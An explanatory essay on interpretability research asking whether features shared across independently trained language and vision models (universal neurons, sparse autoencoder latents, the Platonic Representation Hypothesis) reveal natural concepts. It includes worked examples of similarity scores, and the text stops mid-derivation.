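# Shared representations across independently trained language models as evidence of natural concepts

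## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Laboratories train these models separately, each from its own random starting point, and nothing in the procedure forces two models to store what they have learned in the same way. Yet researchers often find similarities when they compare the internals of separately trained models. Texts that have similar internal representations in one model tend to have similar representations in another, and a component that responds to one recognisable thing often has a counterpart in other models.

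Some researchers take this agreement as evidence about the world. They reason that if learners with no contact arrive at the same concepts, the concepts probably belong to the subject matter rather than to any one learner. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) takes no position on whether the concepts it extracts are real parts of a model or a convenient description of it, but says its cross-model results suggest these concepts have "some existence beyond individual models". Whether that inference is sound depends on exactly what agrees with what, and explaining this requires defining some terms.

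### Representations, layers and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the old ones by multiplying them by learned weights, adding the results and applying a simple non-linear function. The list that the model computes for an input at a given layer is its representation of that input at that layer. The list is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry.

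A feature is something in these representations that responds to one recognisable property of the input. It may be a single neuron (one position in the list) or a direction (a fixed weighted combination of positions). *Zoom In* (2020) gives the example of a curve detector, a neuron in an image-recognition network that fires for curved edges at one orientation. To check this, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues optimised images to excite the neuron and found that the images contained curves. When they rotated a picture that excited it, the neuron stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also set the weights by hand, following their account of how the detector works, and got a close imitation of the original.

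### Why two models' vectors do not line up

Comparing two models by feeding both the same text and checking whether they produce the same numbers fails for more than one reason.

Models differ in width, the number of entries in their main vector. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The smaller model therefore has no entry 700 to compare with the larger model's.

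Equal widths would not make the vectors much easier to compare, because the order of the entries is arbitrary. If the neurons in a layer are shuffled and the weights attached to them are shuffled to match, the network behaves exactly as before. Where no non-linear function acts on the entries one at a time, one can also rotate the whole space and let the next layer's weights undo the rotation. Suppose one model represents "cat" as (3, 1) and "dog" as (2, 2). A second model has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, so its vectors are (−1, 3) and (−2, 2). Neither entry for "cat" matches, though the rotation makes no important difference between the models.

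Comparing language models poses an additional difficulty because two models may split the same sentence into different tokens. If one splits "unhappiness" into two tokens and the other into three, vectors at the same position after that word no longer represent the same text in both models. To avoid this problem, researchers can average the vectors over a whole passage or compare only models that share a tokenizer.

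In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) tested the naive comparison by feeding the output of one image network's early layers directly into the later layers of another. The combined network misclassified more than 99% of images, compared with 43% for the intact network.

The two models' vectors can still be compared in two ways. One is to learn a map, a function fitted to carry one model's vectors into the other's space. The other is to ignore the individual entries and compare relations between inputs. In the example above, the inner product of "cat" and "dog" (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) is 8 in both models, because rotation doesn't change inner products. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a representation by its full table of inner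 products, and standard scores such as mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure how well two such tables agree. A flexible enough map can fit unrelated vectors, and a similarity score can be well above zero by luck, so neither result means much without a chance baseline, the score that two unrelated representations would get under the same procedure.

### Sparse autoencoders

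Comparing features instead of whole vectors requires finding the features first. Many neurons look like poor candidates because they respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Bricken and colleagues found a language-model neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

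A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It is a small second network which learns to rewrite each vector of the first as a sum of a few items from a long list. The list is the dictionary, and each item on it is a latent. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, a vector x becomes

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ says how strongly latent i is active. The encoder computes the strengths:

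fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ and cᵢ are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up. Training then lowers a loss with two parts,

loss = (squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ)

The second part is a penalty proportional to the total activity, and λ sets its weight. Fixing the directions at length 1 prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty just by shrinking its strengths and lengthening its directions to match.

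Suppose a toy model has two neurons and stores three concepts, "cat", "Tuesday" and "French", along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neither neuron stands for a single concept. A text about cats produces the vector (2, 0). If the encoder uses the same three directions and no offsets, it computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns exactly (2, 0), and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also rebuild (2, 0), because the three directions sum to zero. But the loss would then be 0.5, so the penalty favours the answer in which only "cat" is active.

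If "cat" and "Tuesday" both occur at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), the encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the reconstruction is half the size it should be. This small SAE works only because its concepts seldom occur together, which is the assumption behind the whole method.

Bricken and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded vectors. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on that same layer, and studied the one with 4,096 latents most closely. They chose the number of latents, so what counts as "the features" of a model depends partly on the analyst. This matters for any argument that draws conclusions about the world from a model's features.

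Comparing models may not always require SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAEs do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which came from design flaws in one old image network. If this work holds up, researchers can compare models neuron by neuron, which leaves the analyst one fewer choice to make. Researchers currently use both methods, and "feature" refers to the units compared in either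 one.

### Three claims of rising strength

"The models learned the same concept" can mean at least three things:

1. Several models share a feature.
2. The feature captures a regularity of the data on which those models trained.
3. The regularity marks a division in the world that exists apart from human description.

Even showing that two models share a feature is harder than it sounds, because importantly different features can be highly correlated. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies. Both would respond to ordinary photographs of dogs. Telling them apart would require images of fur coats or hairless dogs, and the standard image set used to compute a correlation may contain few of either.

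Even if the features match, they might reflect how people build models rather than anything in the data. For example, networks with the same architecture could all develop a feature that tracks a token's position in the text, whatever the text is about. The architecture would then be a shared cause, meaning something the compared models have in common that could produce the agreement by itself.

The training text is also a shared cause, and a more troublesome one. Astrology columns link early November birthdays with secrecy and passion, so a feature for Scorpio would help a model trained on enough of them to predict which words occur together. A hundred models might form that feature. It would capture a real regularity in what people write, but that regularity gives no reason to think that people born in early November share a temperament.

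A natural concept marks a real division in the world, not one imposed by a particular learner, dataset or analyst. Gold is a standard example. Someone who identifies a sample by its colour and density can predict its melting point and its resistance to acids, and those predictions would hold even if nobody had ever written about gold. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a division real. A division can also be independent of human description and still involve humans. A traffic jam, for example, consists of people's actions, but it delays even drivers who have no word for it.

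### The hypotheses that connect the claims

Universality is the most modest of the three hypotheses. Olah and colleagues gave it its familiar wording in 2020: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They called the hypothesis speculative and their evidence anecdotal. The evidence was mainly that curve detectors and one other family of simple visual features appeared in several image networks of different designs, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects. As stated, the hypothesis concerns only whether features and circuits are shared, though they speculated that biological brains might contain the same features.

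"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", by Huh and colleagues, proposes that networks with different objectives, different data and even different kinds of input, such as images and text, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two projections of the same underlying events, so models that learn enough from either will come to represent those events.

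John Wentworth's Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, described in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself, and that a wide variety of learners will use roughly the same simple summaries as their concepts. Wentworth later developed this into theorems about "natural latents", which are hidden variables that can be inferred from each part of a system and that, once known, make the parts independent of one another.

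One of these parts can be true without the other. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader separated a "useful" from a "unique" abstraction hypothesis, arguing that simple summaries may work well even if there is more than one good set of them, as rival schools within a single science suggest there often is. Another reader found the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, since human ideas of justice also depend on social instincts and evolutionary history. Wentworth replied to the second reader that minds need not all hold the same concepts. People on an equatorial island, for example, may never form the concept of snow. The claim is that natural concepts are spaced apart, so two minds that both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. This is a stronger prediction than similarity between models, and a score that averages over thousands of inputs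 does not test it.

### Early history: image networks, 2014–2015

Experiments on this subject began with image recognition, several years before anyone compared large language models. After their direct hybrid of two networks failed, Lenc and Vedaldi inserted a "stitching layer", a small set of linear filters fitted to translate between the two halves. When the early layers came from another network trained on the same image collection, the error stayed at 43% for a join after the first layer and rose to 50% after the fifth. When they came from a network trained on photographs of places, the figures were 43% and 65%. Early layers were nearly interchangeable, while late ones depended more on the task. However, the filters were trained on correctly labelled images, so they could compensate for some of the differences between the networks. A good score therefore shows that the needed information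 was present in a form that linear filters could use, but not that the two networks had the same features.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues tested whether individual neurons match across separately trained networks. They trained four networks of the same design on the same images, changing only the random starting weights, and correlated each neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another. Some pairs matched almost perfectly. But 17% of neurons in the first layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, and that share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers before falling to 75% in the fifth.

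Li and colleagues found more matches between networks when they compared small groups of neurons instead of single ones. They could predict a first-layer neuron from an average of 4.7 neurons in the other network, and a second-layer neuron from 2.5, almost as well as from the whole layer. They suggested that one network might use six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, with both sets covering the same region of the space along different axes. In the later layers, predictions were poor even with every neuron as input, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Most middle-layer neurons still had no close counterpart, even though the four networks shared a design and training images.

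## Neurons that recur in five training runs of GPT-2

Li and colleagues matched neurons across image networks in 2015. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues did the same for language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They compared five versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design that is tiny by current standards, and chose conditions that favour agreement. The models had the same architecture and training text, and differed only in random seed, the number used to generate the starting weights. Models with less in common would presumably match less well, so the result is a rough upper limit for this kind of test.

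### How the comparison worked

These neurons are in the model's feed-forward (MLP) layers. Each one computes a single number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the model's running total. GPT-2 medium has 24 of these layers with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in all.

Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, through the models. They then correlated every neuron in the first model with every neuron in each of the other four, which means nearly 10 billion correlations per pair of models. For neurons i and j with activations vᵢ and vⱼ, means μ and standard deviations σ, the correlation is

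ρ = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

It is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

The best of 98,304 candidates will look fairly good even if no true counterpart exists. As a baseline, the researchers multiplied each layer of the other model by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the space, and searched the resulting mixtures for the best match. The mixtures carry the same information as the neurons, but none of them is a neuron. A neuron's score, which they call its excess correlation, is

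excess = average over the other four models of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no principled threshold exists. In the medium GPT-2, 1,253 neurons passed, about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, another small open model, but 4.16% in the small GPT-2. One explanation they offered is that larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size can't fully explain the difference because Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as the small GPT-2.

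Neurons that matched in one of the other models usually matched in all of them. Among the universal neurons, the highest and lowest of the four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. These neurons also have unusually large weights, stay inactive most of the time and occasionally fire very strongly, while the activations of the other neurons mostly follow a bell curve.

### A severe test that misses some shared features

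Matching neurons can create little agreement by itself. The researchers only picked the best candidate for each match, which the baseline corrects for, and they fitted no map between the models and trained no dictionary. Since the order of neurons is arbitrary and each model started from different random weights, neurons that fire on the same tokens in all five models are good evidence that training produced the same feature five times.

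A failure to match is much weaker evidence, because another model may spread the same feature over several neurons. Suppose a neuron in one model has activation f, and two neurons in a second model compute (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2, where g is an unrelated feature of equal variance. Adding the two neurons recovers f exactly, up to a constant factor. But each neuron correlates with f at only 0.71, and subtracting a baseline of 0.25 leaves 0.46, which is too low to count as a match. If the second model spreads f evenly over n neurons in this way, each correlation is 1/√n. With four neurons it is 0.5, which is too low whatever the baseline is.

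The same formula also applies when both models have perfectly tidy neurons but divide a topic differently. If a neuron in one model fires for any of five rare words that occur equally often, and its nearest counterpart in the other fires for only one of them, their correlation is about 1/√5, or 0.45.

The baseline can also exclude close matches. A neuron that has a correlation of 0.8 with one in another model is excluded if a random mixture reaches 0.35. So the 1–5% range counts features that several models each represent with a single neuron. All five models could share more features than that.

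### Universal neurons that respond to text

To find out what the universal neurons do, Gurnee and colleagues read many examples and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token as having or lacking some property and measures how much of a neuron's variance the label explains.

The most common are unigram neurons, which fire when the current token is a particular word or piece of a word. They are mainly in the first two layers and often have several near-duplicates. Each neuron in one subclass fires for a single letter and, more weakly, for tokens that begin with it. The researchers found universal neurons of this type for 18 of the 26 letters. Other neurons depend on the previous token, such as one that fires if that token contains a comma. Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals or verb forms. Semantic neurons fire for topics or contexts such as medical abstracts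 and non-English text, and three of them fire most strongly for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, respectively.

These neurons all respond to regularities in the training text, but few seem to match divisions in the world outside it. A neuron for the letter "d" reflects how English is spelled. The Canada neuron is a better candidate, since Canada has a border and a government regardless of what anyone writes. But the correlation shows only that five models trained on the same text grouped the same words.

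Gurnee and colleagues identified another group of neurons by their effect on the output. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the model's final matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. One neuron raises the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, while another lowers the probability of tokens containing an opening bracket. In all five medium models, neurons that promote a group of tokens became more common in layers after the midpoint, and neurons that suppress a group became much more common in the very last layers. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. The models are therefore similar in how they arrive at a prediction, for groups of tokens as different as years and brackets.

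### Universal neurons that manage the network

Some recurring neurons have little to do with what the text is about. For example, position neurons fire according to how far into the text the current token is. They passed the same correlation test as the unigram neurons, so they are just as universal by that standard.

Other neurons switch attention heads off. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens, and the weights it gives those tokens must add up to one, so it can't ignore them all. Instead, heads often put all their weight on a marker at the start of the text. In the medium GPT-2, the median head's output for that marker is about 19 times smaller than its average output for other tokens, so attending to the marker has little effect. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted one layer-4 neuron's contribution to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the marker and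 its output grew. They found these neurons by inspecting the weights of one model, so the evidence that they recur is weaker than for the families above.

The best-documented case is the entropy neuron, which widens or narrows the spread of next-token probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer with very large weights and almost no direct effect on any token's score. This was odd, because training penalises large weights and a neuron in the last layer can only affect the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains the mechanism. Before GPT-2 computes its token scores, it rescales its final vector to a standard size. In the small GPT-2, this vector has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in that space hardly affect the scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. This makes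 the vector longer, so the rescaling shrinks its other components.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which become probabilities of 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron doubles the size of the vector, the scores shrink to 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The order of the tokens is the same, but the model is less confident. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues removed neurons while holding the rescaling factor fixed. Holding it fixed eliminated much of the effect that removing six entropy neurons had on the model's loss, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

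Researchers have found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which come from several different developers. The evidence that these neurons recur is therefore stronger than for most of the unigram neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues matched only within one model family at a time. But entropy neurons don't correspond to any object or topic. They exist because these networks all rescale their last vector, so the shared architecture is a plausible cause of the agreement. Since a feature can be universal without representing anything in the world, anyone arguing from recurrence to natural concepts first has to identify what the recurring feature does.

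The two groups are not perfectly distinct. Entropy neurons do react to the input. When Stolfo and colleagues fed the small GPT-2 a passage twice in a row, four of the six changed their activation substantially on the second pass, and holding one of them at its earlier average cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which regulate confidence by pushing the predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text, a real statistic of the corpus.

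### Emergence, persistence and ablation

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. Using 5 million tokens, they compared each neuron with those of one other model at a time, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. On average, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. Most of the matching neurons had therefore formed before the first measurement, a quarter of the way through training, and the study doesn't show when.

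More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The figure was above 90% in the last two of the twelve layers and lowest in the layers just before the middle. The choice of threshold greatly changes the totals but not the trend. At 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% passed one of 0.6.

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero. The models' predictions changed substantially and their loss rose, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. This is consistent with unigram neurons being mostly in the first two layers, where they supply basic information about the current token.

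The comparison with other neurons is harder to accept. The paper reports that deleting all non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of the neurons hardly matter, which would be very surprising, and the paper doesn't make clear how large the control group was. Universal neurons also have larger weights than average, so deleting them should do more harm than deleting the same number of others. The ablations show that universal neurons matter to the model, but this could be because of their larger weights rather than their universality.

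### Tidy neurons and the low count

Gurnee and colleagues took their low count of recurring neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does. If a typical neuron mixes several unrelated features, two models can share every feature and still have few matching neurons, because each model mixes them differently.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) make this explanation more precise in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared language models from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) with up to 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated partner. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so their counts can't be compared with the 1–5%. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend with size. In trained networks, the number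 of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a 50-fold increase from 40,000 to 2 million neurons gives 7 to 15 times as many matches. Larger models therefore share more neurons, but the shared neurons are a smaller fraction of the total.

Their theory is that a network has limited capacity to give features their own neurons. If the importance of the r-th most important feature falls as r^(−β), with β above 1, and separating a feature from the others brings diminishing returns, the network does best by isolating the most important features and leaving the rest mixed. The number of isolated features then grows as N^(1/β) for N neurons, so the measured exponents imply a β between about 1.4 and 2. But the theory assumes mixing, and it can fit any exponent between 0 and 1 by adjusting β, so the fit is weak evidence that the unmatched neurons are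 mixtures.

Work from late 2026 suggests that most neurons have one main role. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main role and another 7% have two related ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in a different Qwen model have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though they accept that some have several. Shone and Dunlap show how a neuron can look more mixed than it is. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

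These claims are about neurons within one model, and a neuron can have one clear function without matching a neuron in another model. Cammarata reports that a small image network may have one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several more specific ones. Cammarata also describes a neuron that detected "iy" early in training, then "diy" as well, and eventually "do it yourself". If two models of the same size divided concepts among their neurons differently, both would have interpretable neurons, but the correlation between those neurons could still be low. Part of the shortfall may also come from weak activations that hardly affect the model's predictions. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's expert layers, loss rose by 2.9%, but a correlation over all tokens includes such weak activations.

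The five models could have the same concepts but mix them differently across neurons, which would explain why so few neurons recur. But if the 2026 findings hold for models like GPT-2, their neurons mix concepts too little for that. At least some of the mismatch would then probably mean that the models divided the same text into somewhat different concepts, which would count against Wentworth's prediction that natural concepts are spaced apart.

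It is too early to rely on this. GPT-2 is an old design, and its neurons may be messier than Qwen's. Dravid and colleagues found that unmatched neurons were less selective than matched ones, but for language models they measured selectivity by whether a neuron's output favours a few particular tokens. A neuron can have one clear function without doing this. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the sparsity results of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. Across 23 open models, the share of neurons needed to keep predictions nearly intact fell with size within each dense family, but the number needed per token rose. In Gemma 3, it rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same group is preparing a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

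## Vision and language models that place the same inputs near each other

The five GPT-2 models learned from the same text, so the neurons they share may reflect only that text. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that strong models trained on one dataset could become similar just because they are better at picking up its quirks. Agreement between models is better evidence about the world if they learned from different datasets, and better still if one learned from images and the other from text.

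Huh and colleagues centred their case for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on this comparison. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. In the hypothesis, the shadows are datasets of pictures and text, and the objects are the events in the world that produced them.

### Measuring agreement without a learned map

A vision model can't read a caption and a language model can't see a picture, so the comparison needs matched pairs, each consisting of a picture xᵢ and a caption yᵢ that describes it. Each model then gets its own table of similarities between inputs, called its kernel:

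K_img(i, j) = f_img(xᵢ) · f_img(xⱼ)

K_text(i, j) = f_text(yᵢ) · f_text(yⱼ)

Here f is the function that turns an input into a vector, and the dot is the inner product. Two models count as aligned if their kernels are similar, for example if "apple" is about as close to "orange" in the language model as a picture of an apple is to a picture of an orange in the vision model. Comparing kernels requires no learned map, so the agreement can't come from one.

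The mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) uses only part of each kernel. For each input i, one finds the k closest inputs in model A, N_A(i), and the k closest in model B, N_B(i), and counts how many they have in common:

mKNN = average over all i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose two toy models represent six inputs as vectors of length 1 in a plane. Each vector is then just a direction, and the kernel entry for two inputs is the cosine of the angle between them. In the vision model, the dolphin and the submarine are 15° apart (an entry of 0.97), because both photographs show a long grey shape in water. In the language model they are 75° apart (0.26). With k = 2, the neighbours are:

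| Input | Picture's direction | Caption's direction | Two nearest pictures | Two nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 0° | dog, dolphin | dog, dolphin | 1 |
| Dog | 10° | 10° | cat, dolphin | cat, dolphin | 1 |
| Dolphin | 60° | 35° | shark, submarine | shark, dog | 0.5 |
| Shark | 65° | 50° | dolphin, submarine | dolphin, dog | 0.5 |
| Submarine | 75° | 110° | shark, dolphin | bus, shark | 0.5 |
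| Bus | 130° | 130° | submarine, shark | submarine, shark | 1 |

The average is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, but with so few inputs even unrelated models would share many neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the expected score for n inputs and unrelated representations is k/(n − 1), which is 0.4 in the example. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the expected score is only about 0.01.

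Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole kernel instead. One first centres each model's representations by subtracting their average vector from all of them, then computes the two kernels K and L and measures how well they match:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs. For linear CKA, which uses plain inner products as here, this equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where X and Y hold one centred representation per row and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the toy example CKA is 0.82, and shuffling the captions lowers it to 0.25 on average.

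Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Rotating a space or rescaling it uniformly doesn't change the score, but stretching one axis does. They wanted this sensitivity because, as they proved, a score that ignores every invertible linear change can't distinguish between any two representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs.

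The two scores therefore measure different things. In the example, the bus's nearest picture is 55° away and its nearest caption only 20° away, but the mKNN score is still perfect because the neighbours are the same. CKA also depends on how far the bus is from the cat.

### Stronger vision models have more similar neighbours

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another: 17 transformers and 61 convolutional networks, one of them untrained. To measure competence, they fitted a linear classifier to each model's representations on 19 image-classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by number of tasks solved and computed mKNN within each group, using 10 neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places.

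Models that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with each other, while weak models differed from both the strong models and one another. Most other similarity scores ranked the pairs of vision models in much the same order.

However, the models differed in training data as well as competence. Dozens of the convolutional networks had each been trained on a different image collection, many of them synthetic. A network trained only on synthetic images is likely to do badly on photographs and also to represent them unusually. The strong models may therefore be alike partly because they were trained on similar images.

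### Wikipedia pictures and their captions

For the main experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They tested three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and five families of vision transformers, each in several sizes. At every layer, they averaged a language model's vectors over the caption and took a vision model's summary vector for the picture. They clipped extreme entries, scaled all vectors to length 1 and computed mKNN with k = 10. Since nobody knew which layers might match, they compared every layer of the language model with every layer of the vision model and kept the highest score.

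The better a language model was at predicting web text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their 10 neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 means strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured alignment on the same Wikipedia pairs. Two vision models scored 0.54 and two language models about 0.5, while a newer vision model and a newer language model scored 0.14. Even two models of the same kind share only about half of their neighbours, so a realistic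 ceiling is nearer 0.5 than 1. The agreement between pictures and captions is well above chance, but only about a third of the agreement between models of the same kind.

Comparing many pairs of layers and keeping only the best score raises that score even for unrelated models. Gröger and colleagues found that the mKNN trend remains after correcting for this, but *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend weakens with newer language models and larger image collections.

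Some of the vision models learned from language as well as images, but this can't account for most of their agreement with the language models. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions and, as expected, matched the language models best. The image classifiers learned from category labels that people wrote. Only two of the five families, DINOv2 and MAE, learned from images alone, and DINOv2 still scores 0.135 against an OpenLLaMA language model in the rerun by Koepke and colleagues.

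The result depends more on the choice of score. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict, since the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They then switched to another measure, but also tested a family of scores between it and CKA. The trend became clearer as they restricted the comparison to fewer and closer neighbours. These extra tests make the switch less suspicious than a change of measure after a disappointing result would normally be. They also suggest that the models increasingly agree about which inputs are most alike, and much less about how everything else is arranged.

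The researchers also found that language models that matched DINOv2 more closely did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. But larger models tend to do better on most tests, so this correlation doesn't show that the match itself makes a model more capable.

### Three reasons why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could lead models to the same representation. One is the number of tasks a model must perform. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on the shape of the ears, but if it must also determine breed, posture and distance, fewer representations will work for all the tasks. Predicting text is effectively many tasks at once, because the next word may depend on grammar, geography or arithmetic.

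This argument has a gap, because fewer solutions can still be quite different from one another. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make part of the argument precise for networks with similar layered designs. They measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of non-linear units that a given layer needs to solve it. If a linear map carries one network's representations exactly onto the other's, both at that layer and at the next, then at least m of the layer's units have one-to-one counterparts in the other network. If both networks are as small as the task allows, a linear match at the last layer also implies a match at all earlier ones.

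However, the theorems assume a linear match and don't show that learning from pictures and learning from text would produce one. The guarantee is also weak for a layer with many more units than the task needs. If GPT-2's layers are like this, the theorems are compatible with its low count of matching neurons.

Greater capacity is another proposed pressure toward similar representations. If a training objective has one best representation, a large network is more likely to come close to it, while small networks end up with different approximations. Kornblith and colleagues had already found that wider networks learn more similar representations, though width alone can also inflate CKA. For models with different objectives, the argument works only if those objectives have nearly the same best representation, which is a large part of the hypothesis itself.

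Extra capacity also creates a problem, since a large network can fit the same data in more ways than a small one. Huh and colleagues therefore include a bias towards simple solutions in their argument. Training methods often penalise large weights, and training seems to produce simple fits even without such a penalty. If this bias grows with model size, large models should end up in a smaller set of solutions despite having more available.

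But what counts as simple may depend on a network's design. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments. The networks had the same design but received their input from different fixed image encoders. Those with transformer encoders grew more alike during training, but the one with a convolutional encoder did not. It was also the weakest planner in four of the five environments, so its failure to converge may reflect low competence as much as its encoder's design.

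### A derivation for an idealised world

These pressures could explain why models become alike but not what they would all represent. Huh and colleagues offer a possible answer, based on a simplified world made up of a sequence of separate events. Every event produces exactly one picture and one text, and either is enough to identify the event.

Their learner is contrastive, which means that it learns to tell two kinds of pairs apart. Positive pairs are observations that occurred close together in time, and negative pairs are independent random draws. The learner's score for a pair is the inner product of its two vectors. The best possible score is the log odds that the pair is positive, and Bayes' rule gives

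log [P(positive | a, b) / P(negative | a, b)] = log [P_near(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

P_near(a, b) is the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are their overall frequencies. The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose rain and open umbrellas each make up 10% of observations. Pairing observations at random would combine them 1% of the time. If they make up 5% of positive pairs, their PMI is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. If they were unrelated, their PMI would be 0.

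A perfectly trained learner therefore has a kernel equal to PMI plus a constant. Since every event has exactly one picture and one text, pictures of rain and umbrellas occur together exactly as often as descriptions of them do. The PMI is the same in both, so

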